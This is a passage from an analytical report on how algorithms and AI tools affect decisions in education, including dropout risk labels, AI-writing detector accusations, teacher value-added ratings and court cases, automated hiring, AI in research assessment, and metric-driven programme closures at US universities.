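The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so there may have been no benefit. Being labelled moderate risk instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). These estimates apply only to students near the cut-offs in districts that used the system.

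A label could also harm a student by changing how staff treat them. A teacher who has seen "high risk" beside a student's name may take a missed assignment as a sign that the student is giving up, but put another student's missed assignment down to a bad week. The teacher might then suggest an easier course or expect less. If the student loses interest as a result, the prediction has helped to cause the outcome it predicted. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction continues an old habit of stigmatising the "dropout", however accurate the scores are. A student who wrote for The Markup was surprised to learn that an algorithm used race to predict students' futures, and wanted the state to use the information to improve schools in places such as the north side of Milwaukee.

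The graduation figures make a large overall harm to students near the cut-off unlikely, since even the bottom of the confidence interval is only a two-point fall. But extra tutoring could have hidden the effect of lower expectations, and a student can graduate on time after years of being underestimated.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to use an early-warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that chronic absence fell slightly after a year, with no change in suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that such systems can also reduce course failure. Education Week (2024) describes Yusuf Canbolat's study of a large urban district, where an early-warning system correctly identified students with severe attendance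 problems, but attendance improved only among those from high-income families. Perhaps those families could do more once the school had warned them.

A warning helps only if someone acts on it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that Wisconsin gave schools no firm rules for responding to the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. The state therefore couldn't tell whether a label usually led to tutoring, a phone call home or nothing.

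Wisconsin may not have needed risk scores for individual students. Perdomo and colleagues built a second model using only school and district data, such as size and local incomes. Of the 11% of students this model rated most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% of the equivalent group from a model that also used individual records. The two groups were similar enough that the same help would probably have done about as much good in either. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts, so the state could have sent money and staff to those schools without labelling individual students. However, this approach overlooks struggling students in successful schools.

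Wisconsin stopped providing the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) said it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students. The department later announced a record graduation rate of 92% in 2024–25 (*New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*). Most of those students started high school while the system was still running, so the rate doesn't show that schools manage better without the scores. There is little recent evidence on systems still in use. The Wisconsin evaluation, which Perdomo and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2025, remains among the most informative, although the system it covers is no longer in use.

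### Accusations based on AI detectors

AI-writing detectors score a text on features of its style, and a lecturer or exam board chooses the score above which the work is treated as suspicious. A wrong accusation can have severe consequences. Ofqual's *Talking to students about AI in coursework* (2026) warns that students who submit AI-generated coursework without disclosing it can lose a whole qualification.

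A detector has two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of honest work that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of AI-written work that it flags. Neither is the chance that an accused student is innocent, which also depends on how many students cheated:

share of flagged students who are innocent = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db]

Here f is the false-positive rate, d is the detection rate and b is the share of students who broke the rules. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students submitted AI-written essays, and the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 80 guilty students and 45 innocent ones, so 36% of the flagged students did nothing wrong.

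The table keeps the detection rate at 80% and changes the other two assumptions. None of these figures describes a particular detector.

| Share of students who broke the rules | Innocent share of those flagged, 1% false-positive rate | Innocent share of those flagged, 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 36% |
| 30% | 3% | 13% |

If a supplier advertises its detector as "99% accurate on human writing", more than a third of the accused students could still be innocent in a class where cheating is rare. Where cheating is common, most accusations would be right, but that doesn't help an honest student prove their innocence. A detector score of 92% also doesn't mean there is a 92% chance that the student cheated.

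The risk of a false flag also grows over a degree. If a student submits 30 honest essays and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. In practice the flags may not be independent. A student whose natural style resembles AI writing could be accused repeatedly, and each accusation would seem to confirm the previous one.

Other evidence can make a finding much more reliable. Suppose a lecturer interviews the 125 flagged students from the first example about their essays, and 60% of the guilty students and 10% of the innocent ones can't explain their own arguments. Then 48 guilty students and four or five innocent ones fail the interview. Innocent students made up 36% of those flagged, but they make up only about 9% of those who fail. Drafts and a document's editing history could reduce that share further. A second detector would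 add less, because it may measure the same features and make the same mistakes.

Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), published in April, advises exam boards and other awarding organisations to treat technological tools as sources of evidence and not to let them decide a case alone. It also advises them to consider the risk of false positives and false negatives. The advice creates no new legal requirements. It gives no error rates, so each organisation has to find out how reliable its own tools are.

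Staff are also under pressure to find cheating. JCQ, which represents the exam boards, says teachers must investigate if they doubt that a student wrote the work. In March 2026, Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, used his *Letter to awarding organisation Chief Executives about malpractice* to ask for stronger measures against the misuse of AI in coursework. A teacher who sees a high AI detector score before reading an essay may find the writing suspiciously smooth, much as a suggested mark can influence a marker's judgement. Reading the essay and talking to the student before looking at the score would reduce this risk.

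Exam boards can avoid some accusations by changing the task. Where no other safeguard works, Ofqual suggests more supervision or a different assessment, but warns that removing internet access can also stop students from showing the research skills a course is meant to assess.

### Who could notice an error, and who could reverse it

| Decision | Who could notice an error | Who could reverse it |
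|---|---|---|
| A-level grade | The teacher and the student, as soon as they saw the grade | Ofqual and the exam boards, which in the end dropped the formula for everyone |
| Dropout label | Hardly anyone, because one student's graduation does not prove a risk score wrong | A counsellor, by ignoring the label |
| AI-writing accusation | The student, who knows who wrote the work | The teacher or panel hearing the case, if they accept other evidence |

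In 2020, teachers knew which results looked wrong, but Ofqual, which had the power to change them, mainly saw statistics. When students needed to appeal, there was no working process for teachers to share what they knew about an individual student with someone who could change the result.

Wisconsin's counsellors had the power from the start, but a counsellor who saw only the students at the top of the list would never have learned that someone further down needed help more. The state could have detected such errors by having counsellors meet a random sample of students rated low-risk and recording what help each student received. It could also have shown families the label and the records behind it, so parents could correct a wrong attendance figure or explain a term of absences.

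When an AI detector flags an essay, the student knows who wrote it but is also the suspect, so a denial is weak evidence by itself. The university therefore needs to hear the student's evidence before it records a finding, and to prove the case with more than the detector's score. Otherwise an honest student has to prove that a machine did not write the essay, and a student who wrote it in one sitting may have no drafts to show.

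## What happens when algorithms hire and appraise teachers and academics?

American school districts were rating teachers by algorithm years before AI could read a job application, and some teachers challenged their ratings in court. The courts explained how the scores worked and what a teacher could do about a wrong one. No university case appears to have produced a comparable record, so the evidence on academics comes mostly from policies, surveys and experiments.

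### How a value-added model rates a teacher

A value-added model rates a teacher by how far pupils' test scores differ from the scores a statistical model predicted for them. In its simplest form:

value added = average of (pupil's actual score − pupil's predicted score)

The predictions come mainly from pupils' earlier test results, so a teacher with a weak class can get a good rating if the pupils do better than predicted. This is fairer than comparing raw results.

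The average also depends on luck, such as who was ill on the day of the test. If luck typically moves one pupil's score by s points, it moves the average of n pupils by about s/√n, which is called the standard error. Houston's school district divided each teacher's value added by its standard error and sorted the results into five ratings. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas set out these ratings in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The last column below gives the chance that an exactly average teacher would get each rating, assuming luck follows a normal distribution.

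| Value added ÷ standard error | Houston's rating | Chance for an average teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above | 2% |
| 1 to 2 | Above | 14% |
| −1 to 1 | No detectable difference | 68% |
| −2 to −1 | Below | 14% |
| Less than −2 | Well below | 2% |

Suppose a teacher has 25 pupils and luck typically moves a pupil's score by 10 points, so the standard error of the class average is 10/√25, or 2. Her pupils score one point below their predictions on average. Dividing −1 by 2 gives −0.5, which is in the middle band. The next year she teaches just as well, but four pupils take the test with a fever and each loses 20 points. This lowers the class's average difference from prediction by 80/25, or 3.2 points, to −4.2. Dividing by 2 gives −2.1, so she is now rated "well below" average.

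Even without an outbreak of illness, a district with 4,000 equally good teachers would give about 90 of them the lowest rating each year by chance.

### Sheri Lederman's fall from 14 to 1

Sheri Lederman had taught in Great Neck, a suburb of New York City, since 1997. In 2012–13 the state's value-added model scored her 14 out of 20, which counted as "Effective". A year later it scored her 1, which counted as "Ineffective", although her fourth-grade pupils had done about as well as the previous class. Some 61% of them met the state standard in English and 72% in maths, compared with a state average of 31%.

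Her principal and the district's superintendent both described these results as "extraordinarily effective teaching", but neither could change the score, and Lederman could not appeal against it. She also could not know during the year what results her pupils needed, because her score depended on how other teachers' pupils did. She sued the state, and the New York Supreme Court in Albany County, a trial court despite its name, ruled in her favour in *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016).

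Pupils who already get nearly everything right have little room to improve, and two mistakes can lower their scores a lot. One of Lederman's pupils had scored 394 in third-grade maths, at the top of the state's range, and the model predicted 399 for fourth grade. The pupil answered 64 of 66 questions correctly, which converted to a score of 377, and Lederman got 27 points out of 100 for that pupil.

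Small classes made her score less reliable too. If teachers' real effects on scores typically differ by t points, the share of the variation in value-added scores that comes from teaching is

t² / (t² + s²/n)

If s is 10 points and t is 2, that share is 50% for a class of 25 but only 26% for a class of nine. Averaging three classes of 25 raises the share to 75% if the teacher's effect stays the same. These values imply that teachers account for about 4% of the variation in individual pupils' scores, within the range of 1% to 14% that Linda Darling-Hammond of Stanford University gave the court. Jesse Rothstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the court that value-added models work only if they average several years, whereas New York had rated Lederman on one year.

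The state replied that she was confusing achievement with growth. Her pupils scored well, but 26 of 32 had done worse than similar pupils elsewhere. The state's expert also looked at the 100 teachers whose pupils had earlier scores closest to those of her pupils. Of these, 85 were rated effective or better, almost the same as the 84% that the state fixed in advance for all teachers. This is some evidence that the model was not biased against teachers of high-scoring classes in general, but the judge found that the comparison lacked detail, and it doesn't explain why one teacher's score fell so sharply.

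Those fixed percentages troubled the judge most. The state always rated 7% of teachers "Ineffective", the lowest category, and would have done so even if every teacher in New York had improved. He also pointed to the unexplained drop from 14 to 1 and the difficulty of showing growth in pupils who were already near the top. He ruled that Lederman's score was "arbitrary and capricious", which in law means it had no sound basis in reason or the facts.

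The ruling cancelled only Lederman's score for that year. The judge declined to rule on the model itself because the state had already changed the rules. It had introduced an appeal procedure and stopped the use of these scores in employment decisions for four years. By then, Lederman's next score had returned to "Effective".

### Houston's secret calculation

Houston put more weight on its scores. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' progress counted for half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its equations and code secret, even from the district.

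The district admitted that it did not check the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, although he had much more access to the code than any teacher. A teacher who found a mistake could not get it corrected promptly. The district explained that it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, and that this could change every other teacher's score.

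The district argued that the score was only one factor and that an officer hearing a dismissal case could ignore it. But the district had set a target of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers whose value-added scores classed them as ineffective, and it judged principals partly on whether the district met that target. The judge, Stephen Smith, wrote that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely disregard the score. Between 20% and 25% of these teachers left each year, far fewer than the district wanted, so people did not follow the scores automatically. Still, a principal who kept a low-scoring teacher was working against the district's target.

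The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to adjust their ratings of classroom teaching to match the value-added scores. The district denied this, and the court left the question open. In 2014–15, pupils' progress officially counted for 30% of the appraisal and classroom teaching for 50%. If supervisors did adjust their ratings to match the scores, the algorithm would have determined up to 80% of the result, even though the form still showed two separate judgements.

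The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas dismissed three of the teachers' four claims before trial. It held that the scores were not too vague, did not treat teachers unequally in the legal sense, and were not irrational, because the US Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". It allowed the teachers to pursue their fourth claim, that the district had denied them a fair procedure. Teachers facing dismissal had a right to enough detail to show any error, and the court found that they had "no meaningful way" to make sure their scores were calculated correctly. Under the ruling, the district could not base dismissals on SAS's trade secrets, though SAS did not have to reveal them.

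The two sides settled in October 2017, before a final verdict. Education Week (2017) reported that the method had put teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving pupils at particular risk. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended value-added dismissals in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

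The Houston ruling concerned whether teachers could check how their scores were calculated, not whether the scores measured good teaching. As with England's A-level formula, openness alone would not have been enough. Even if SAS had published everything, the teacher with four feverish pupils could have lost her job after confirming that her score of −2.1 was calculated correctly.

### Italian teachers sent hundreds of kilometres from home

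In 2015 Italy's education ministry gave permanent contracts to large numbers of teachers and used an algorithm to assign them to provinces and posts. The law required the algorithm to go through each teacher's preferences in order. Yet some experienced secondary teachers ended up in provinces they had never asked for, hundreds of kilometres from home, or at a level of school where they had never taught. A few weeks later, lower-ranked colleagues got posts in their home provinces.

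The order in which the ministry filled posts may explain part of this. It filled existing vacancies first and then a set of additional posts, so higher-ranked teachers may have had to take whatever was left across the country before posts opened near home. But the teachers could not tell whether a bad rule or a programming error was to blame, because the ministry had not shown them how the algorithm worked.

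The Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, upheld their appeal in April 2019 (judgment no. 2270). It ruled that an algorithm used by a public body contains an administrative rule written by people, which must meet the same standards as any other administrative rule. The rule must be "knowable", meaning that those affected can find out who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it reaches decisions, what it gives priority to and which data it uses, in terms that citizens and judges can understand. Courts must also be able to review the whole process, from the design of the software to the data that officials enter.

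The teachers got better posts before the final judgment. In 2017 the court ordered the ministry to reconsider their cases without relying on the automated result, and the ministry corrected their placements in August 2018.

A second group of teachers had similar trouble with a transfer procedure in 2016. In judgment no. 8472 of December 2019, the court found that the inability to understand how the algorithm had allocated posts was enough to invalidate the procedure. To ensure responsibility for automated decisions, it also required that the public body be able to check that a result is logical and lawful, and that the process include a person who can "check, validate or refute" the automated decision. The ministry had argued that the algorithm simply turned its instructions into mathematics, but the court replied that the ministry had to prove this.

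The Italian court also gave trade secrets less protection than the Texas court did. It held that companies that supply tools for public decisions accept the transparency those decisions require.

The court accepted automation in both judgments. It said public bodies should generally be encouraged to automate large procedures with objective criteria, because software is faster and rules out an official's negligence or malice. In December it went further and saw no reason in principle to exclude algorithms from discretionary decisions.

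A ministry can write out the rules of a program that matches teachers with posts. Doing the same for an LLM that ranks job applications would be much harder, since even experts can't fully interpret how such a model reaches a score. A public university in Italy that used one would probably struggle to show that its method was knowable.

### Employers who think they are still deciding

Unlike the teachers in these cases, job applicants often don't know that an algorithm has affected their application, and employers may not realise how much of the decision their software makes.

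The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concludes in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers that automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement. Most of these employers had described their tools as decision support, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The study was not specific to universities. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings don't establish how common the practice is.

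An employer can easily overlook rejections made by software alone. Suppose 200 people apply for a lectureship, software ranks them, and the panel reads the top 30 applications with care. The software rejected the other 170 applicants without anyone reading their applications, even though the panel members can reasonably feel that they chose the new lecturer. The ICO says employers that include meaningful human involvement must apply it consistently to all candidates at the same stage, which this panel did not do.

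The panel could read all 200 applications, or the university could accept that the first stage is automated and provide the safeguards that go with it. These include telling applicants about the software and letting them challenge a rejection and ask for human review. DLA Piper expects many employers with large numbers of applicants to choose automation with safeguards. The ICO reports in *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) that it wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and that they have committed to acting on its recommendations.

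A right to human review helps only applicants who use it, and few may see a reason to, because they seldom know how the other applications compared. The university could check the software's rejections by having the panel read a random 20 of the 170 rejected applications without knowing their ranks. If two of the 20 deserved an interview, the software probably rejected about 17 such applicants in total, though the sample is so small that the true number could be much lower or higher.

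### What universities tell their own staff

Universities have begun to write rules for AI in hiring and appraisal. The University of Greenwich's *AI guidance for Appraisal* dates from May 2025. The University of Michigan's *Guidelines for the Appropriate Use of AI in HR* support using AI throughout a person's employment, with separate guidelines for hiring. The university asks staff to monitor AI for bias and accuracy, be open with applicants and employees, and prioritize human responsibility in decisions.

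Michigan also holds individuals responsible for what they enter into an AI tool and requires "human confirmation" of its output. As with marks, a head of department could give that confirmation whether they had watched the lecturer teach or had only read the AI's draft.

Most of the HR employees whose answers Burrell and Bichsel analysed did not know of any such rules. More than half of the respondents were supervisors, managers or executives, so this lack of awareness is not limited to junior staff. HR employees seem increasingly comfortable using AI to write and generate ideas, but use it less for spreadsheets, analytics and automation. This fits EDUCAUSE's finding that few university staff had used AI to screen applications.

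For now, AI is more likely to be used to draft an academic's appraisal than to score it. As in marking, the draft's wording is less likely to sway a manager who writes down two or three conclusions before asking for it. The manager could also explain those conclusions if the academic questioned them.

### AI in the assessment of research

Academics' prospects also depend on what others think of their research. In the UK, the Research Excellence Framework (REF) assesses universities' research every few years and informs the distribution of about £2 billion of public money a year. Universities decide which publications to submit, and many people may read and rate a paper internally first. The next exercise, REF 2029, is moving away from assessing individuals, but a university that has rated its academics' papers could still use those ratings when deciding whom to promote.

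REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), which the organisers finalised in November 2026, describes the exercise as a process of expert review. Panels in 34 subject areas will assess the submissions during 2029. Research publications count for 55% of the result, case studies of research impact for 25%, and the research environment for 20%. The guidance's table of contents lists no separate section on AI. However, each university must have a code of practice that covers how it selects publications, and a rule on AI would fit naturally there.

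The University of Liverpool already has such a rule. In *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation*, it allows AI to look for missing publications, analyse citations, help match papers with reviewers, edit case studies and model possible submissions. It forbids using AI for REF decisions. Only the responsible committees decide on research quality and what to submit.

The rule is clear, but modelling could make it less clear in practice. To compare possible submissions, a model needs a quality rating for every paper. If people supply the ratings, the software only does arithmetic, but if an AI estimates them, its estimates could pull the committee's own ratings towards them.

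Some universities have gone further than Liverpool allows. *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (2025), a report commissioned by the funding body Research England, found that some already use generative AI to assess the quality of research. According to Research Information's *Scepticism over increased use of AI in research assessment*, the report also found "widespread scepticism" about this among academics and professional staff, and called for national oversight. An earlier article for the Higher Education Policy Institute, *Pause for REFlection*, had called for a common guidebook to make universities' practices consistent.

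Richard Watermeyer of the University of Bristol, the report's lead author, is more hopeful. He told Bristol's student newspaper, in an article by Pippa Largey, that AI could make national research assessment more efficient and equitable. The efficiency argument is strong because experts spend a lot of time rereading papers that other experts reviewed before publication. Whether AI would be fairer depends on how well it judges research.

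### How well models judge research

Recent tests give reasons for caution, although they concern choices about what to research next, not the quality of finished papers. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) put 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering to 14 models. Many changed their answers when the order of the options was swapped, so the paper counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. A model that always chose the first option would be right 50% of the time on average, but never in both orders. A promotions committee that asked a chatbot to compare two candidates might therefore get a different answer if it entered their names in the opposite order.

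*rTaste* (2026) asked AI agents to read a new paper, propose five inexpensive follow-up experiments, and choose among them. The four larger models tested were much better at proposing useful experiments than the two smaller ones. But the agents were weaker at judging their own proposals, and the study found no evidence that the experiment an agent picked was better than the first one it had written.

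Disagreement with experts doesn't always mean that a model is wrong. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 recent machine-learning papers and compared the models' choices with the directions the papers' authors had proposed. Trehan and Chopra deliberately did not treat the authors' choices as correct. Some models consistently preferred other directions, and different models often shared those preferences.

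As in marking, a second model is a poor check on the first if both tend to favour the same kinds of work. An academic can apply to another university if a promotion panel undervalues their work, but if both universities rely on similar models, the second may undervalue it for the same reason.

### What an algorithm can do better than a manager

Managers and panels have failings that an algorithm could correct. A head of department may favour people who work on familiar topics, or give one bad meeting more weight than a year of good teaching. Interviewers may be more generous before lunch than after it. Software can apply the same criteria to every candidate, and a university can test it on thousands of cases before using it, which it can't do with a new head of department. Members of the public whom the ICO consulted accepted that automated decisions could make hiring fairer and more consistent,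 but worried that they could introduce new biases. They were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs, but warier of online tests of behaviour.

Value-added scores contain useful information too. In the Houston case, one of the teachers' experts agreed that there was "pretty good evidence" linking the scores to teachers' effects on test results. A high score could draw attention to an excellent teacher whom a principal had overlooked or disliked. Scores based on several years of data would be much less noisy than the one behind Lederman's "Ineffective" rating.

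The strength of this argument depends on how an employer uses the score. A district could use a low three-year average to decide which classrooms to visit, then send two observers who had not seen the score. If they saw good lessons, the district would have reason to doubt its model, and if they saw poor ones, it would have independent evidence to show the teacher. This would cost more than Houston's system, but the observers would judge the lessons for themselves, and a teacher could dispute their observations without reproducing a secret calculation.

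Consistency is less valuable where the work is hard to measure, as much academic work is. An appraisal could count everyone's publications exactly and still overlook what they did for their doctoral students.

### How people work when an AI will judge them

Being judged by AI may change the work itself. For *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), Almog, Lippman and Martin paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the rest that a human graduate would. Participants earned a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30% for its photograph.

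| | Told that a human would judge | Told that ChatGPT would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of caption | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average mark from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average mark from human graders, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected an AI judge wrote more in less time and pasted text twice as often, which suggests they got more help from tools such as ChatGPT. They were also a little less happy at the thought of getting a high mark, which fits the argument that people value having a person read their work.

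The effect on quality is less clear. Almog and colleagues conclude that quality fell, because among captions of the same length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave lower marks to those from the AI-judged group. But people wrote longer captions because they expected an AI judge, and both kinds of grader gave longer captions higher marks. Adjusting for length therefore removes part of the effect that the experiment was meant to measure. Without the adjustment, the human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT.

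The experiment also shows why employers are interested. ChatGPT graded all the captions for $11.67, and writing and running the program took a day. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480.

An academic career is very different from captioning photographs for 75 minutes, and academics have far more time to learn what a judge rewards. If AI ratings of papers started to affect promotion, some academics would probably test their drafts on the same model and revise them until the rating rose. The REF may already face a similar problem. A professor told Times Higher Education, in *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls*, that using AI to polish the statements about research environment could make universities' submissions indistinguishable. The panels would then have to judge them on evidence that polishing can't supply, such as whether junior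 researchers got the support the statement describes.

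## How do opaque systems gain authority over university strategy?

An academic with excellent appraisals can still lose their job if the university closes their department. In 2025, leaders of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln used scores to help choose six academic programmes to close. The university's Academic Planning Committee told them in *Recommendations on Proposed Budget Reductions* (2025) that nobody had been able to fully validate those scores.

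### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

In a 2016 paper, "How the Machine 'Thinks'", the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reaches its results. Each needs a different remedy.

| Reason | Example in university planning | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A supplier won't reveal how it weights job adverts in a score | Disclosure, or an independent audit |
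| Lack of expertise | Trustees have the formula but can't tell whether it suits a small department | Training, or an adviser who works for neither the supplier nor the managers |
| Complexity | A forecast combines so many inputs that even its designers can't follow it | Checking past forecasts against what happened, or using a simpler model |

Trustees would understand a neural network's forecasts no better if the company published every number in the network. Training the trustees wouldn't help if the company kept the model secret, as Houston's supplier did with its value-added scores.

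Universities can also be secretive about the AI tools they use. The Texas A&M University System planned to audit its course content with an AI tool. The Texas Tribune (2025) found an email in which an administrator offered to share the tool's search terms in person or by phone instead of in writing.

Software can generate an explanation for a model that is too complex to follow, often by changing each input slightly and recording how the output changes. Suppose a model forecasts 40 graduates a year for a course if the city has at least 500 job adverts in the field, and 15 if it has fewer. The city has 480. If the software raises or lowers that number by ten, the forecast stays at 15, so the explanation lists job adverts as unimportant, even though 20 more would raise the forecast to 40. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that any such explanation must be wrong in some cases, because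 an explanation that always matched the model would be identical to it.

A written explanation can also mislead. Gray Decision Intelligence (Gray DI), an American company that sells planning software to universities, uses an LLM to turn dozens of market measures into reports for administrators. David Kinsella, a political scientist and union officer at Portland State University, describes these reports in *Color-Coded Austerity and Shades of Gray*, published by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). A fluent report of this kind is not a record of how the software calculated the scores, just as an AI's comments on an essay are not a record of how it chose the grade.

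### What Nebraska's leaders calculated

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln needed to cut $27.5 million from its budget. According to the university's *Balancing Our Budget*, its leaders compared programmes on teaching measures, such as the number of majors, and research measures, such as grants and citations. They also considered each programme's strength and the needs of the state, so these measures were not the only basis for the cuts.

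To put the measures on one scale, analysts converted them to z-scores:

z = (department's value − average of all departments) / standard deviation

A negative z-score means only that a department is below average. The official documentation, quoted in the UNL Department of Statistics' *The Metrics*, warned that a negative score "does not imply that a unit does something poorly". But the case for closing Educational Administration called it one of the "lower performing units" and cited its negative scores on seven of nine teaching measures and six of eight research measures.

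Some departments will always be below average, even if all do excellent work. If each of the nine teaching measures were a coin toss, about 9% of departments would be negative on seven or more. The true share is probably higher, because a department with few majors is also likely to teach few credit hours.

Comparing research across disciplines caused another problem. UNL used an index from Academic Analytics, which weights articles, books, grants and awards differently in each discipline. Suppose one department scores 0.4 in a field with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another scores 0.6 in a field with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If scores follow a normal distribution, the first department scores higher than 79% of its field and the second scores higher than 69%. Yet the second has the higher index, and it would still rank higher if the indexes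 were converted to campus-wide z-scores.

The UNL Department of Statistics' *Metrics* puts the department's research ahead of about 75% of its peers at American research universities. The department's index fell slightly below zero only when compared with members of the Association of American Universities, an elite group that UNL hoped to rejoin. The university replied that its own data specialists had confirmed that it used z-scores appropriately.

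Some of the underlying data was wrong. Sarah Zuckerman, a professor of educational administration, found that Academic Analytics had recorded only 7% of her national conference presentations over nine years and about 17% of her citations, according to Flatwater Free Press' *As UNL proposes steep budget cuts, statistics faculty ask leadership to check*. Mark Button, the executive vice chancellor, said it was too late to use corrections in that year's cuts.

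Departments facing closure received their own results, but a department needs everyone's data to check the average and standard deviation behind a z-score. The Faculty Senate asked for the complete metrics and was refused. Button told the newspaper there were "proprietary considerations". The UNL Academic Planning Committee's *September 17, 2025 Minutes* (2025) record concerns about the sensitivity of the rankings and possible misuse.

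UNL's scores were opaque because of secrecy and lack of expertise, not complexity. A statistics student with the full data could have checked the arithmetic. The committee admitted that it had lacked the expertise to spot some of the problems other faculty found later.

### How a score becomes the default

The committee voted on each closure in October, and the university's governing board, the Board of Regents, made the final decision in December.

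| Programme | Committee votes against closure | Votes for closure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community and Regional Planning | 19 | 2 | Kept |
| Landscape Architecture | 19 | 2 | Kept |
| Statistics | 13 | 8 | Closed |
| Earth and Atmospheric Sciences | 11 | 9 | Closed |
| Educational Administration | 10 | 11 | Closed, except for one master's degree |
| Textiles, Merchandising and Fashion Design | 9 | 12 | Closed |

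The two programmes that survived had a detailed alternative plan from their college. Committee members who voted to close Statistics or Earth and Atmospheric Sciences pointed out that nobody had offered a viable alternative. Once the departments were on the list, they had to justify staying open, and they had about a month to produce an alternative. The committee had to vote without time to investigate fully whether the closures would lose more in tuition and grants than they saved.

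The committee said it was unclear whether fixing the metrics would have changed the proposal that threatened Statistics, partly because leaders had also used qualitative judgements.

Indiana's procedures contain a similar imbalance. State law sets a minimum number of graduates for each type of degree, such as an average of 15 a year for a bachelor's degree. According to the Indiana Commission for Higher Education's *Degree Program Review Final Recommendations*, six of the seven state institutions chose to eliminate, suspend or merge 371 programmes below the minimum before the law took effect, which required no approval. Higher Ed Dive reports that about 470 others continued with the commission's approval. A number can therefore become the default even when it is public and easy to understand, as these thresholds were. The approvals also show that people can depart from a default when a procedure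 lets them.

Leaders can also make a number influential without ordering anyone to follow it. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill reviewed 275 programmes and flagged areas where degrees or credit hours had fallen by at least 20% over five years. Its provost, Magnus Egerstedt, told professors that he was not shutting anything down as a result, but would show them the data and how he wanted to allocate resources. "You adjust yourself accordingly," he said (Open Campus, *Adjust yourself accordingly*, 2026). This gives departments that want money a reason to pursue whatever the data measures.

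A rule like this puts small programmes at particular risk. If a programme averages 10 graduates a year and the number varies only randomly, the chance of a fall of 20% or more between any two years is about one in three. For a programme that averages 100 graduates, the chance is about 6%.

Targets also depend on assumptions that few people see. When the University of North Texas decided to phase out its linguistics degrees, it cited falling enrolment, high costs and a poor "time to value". It did not at first explain how it had measured this, according to WTOP News' *University of North Texas to cut more than 70 programs and minors* (2026). The university's president later told The Texas Tribune (2026) that it meant the time graduates take to recoup the cost of their degrees, and that the university aimed for less than 10 years. A simple version is

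time to value = (tuition + wages lost while studying) / extra earnings per year

With tuition of $40,000, lost wages of $100,000 and extra earnings of $13,000 a year, a degree takes 10.8 years to pay for itself, which misses the target. If analysts assume that students earn $20,000 from part-time work during the degree, the payback period falls to 9.2 years, which meets the target.

The people best able to challenge a metric or forecast may not stay at the university. Nebraska's closures included the department whose members had found the flaws in the university's metrics. North Texas offered buyouts to faculty with at least 15 years' service, who are the most likely to remember how earlier forecasts turned out.

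Leaders can also fail to consult staff who still work at the university. At Penn State, a review led by consultants recommended closing 47 programmes, including a photography degree. Keith Shapiro, who designed the degree, told Spotlight PA (*‘Morale is low’*) that nobody had consulted him and that the degree used existing courses and staff at no extra cost. The university disputes that it sidelines faculty.

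### Forecasts and colour codes at Portland State

In autumn 2025, Portland State University gave each of its roughly 300 programmes a "vitality report" built on Gray DI's software. Kinsella describes percentile scores in red, orange, yellow and green for student success, market demand, finances and other measures. Leaders would then sort the programmes into groups to grow, sustain, revitalise or "sunset".

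The measure that attracted most attention was the contribution margin:

margin = (revenue credited to the programme − teaching costs) / revenue credited to the programme

The accounting rule a university uses to allocate tuition can change a programme's rating from green to red. Suppose a philosophy department spends $1 million on teaching and its courses bring in $2 million in tuition, giving it a margin of 50%. Many of its students are majoring in other subjects. If the university credits their tuition to those subjects but leaves the teaching costs with philosophy, the department's revenue might be only $0.8 million, and its margin would be −25%.

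At least one of the licensed tools used AI. Sandoval writes in *Predict Program Size Methodology* that it uses machine learning to forecast how many graduates a year a programme could eventually produce at a given institution. Kinsella says it would be equally misleading to claim that AI was running the cuts or that it had no part in them.

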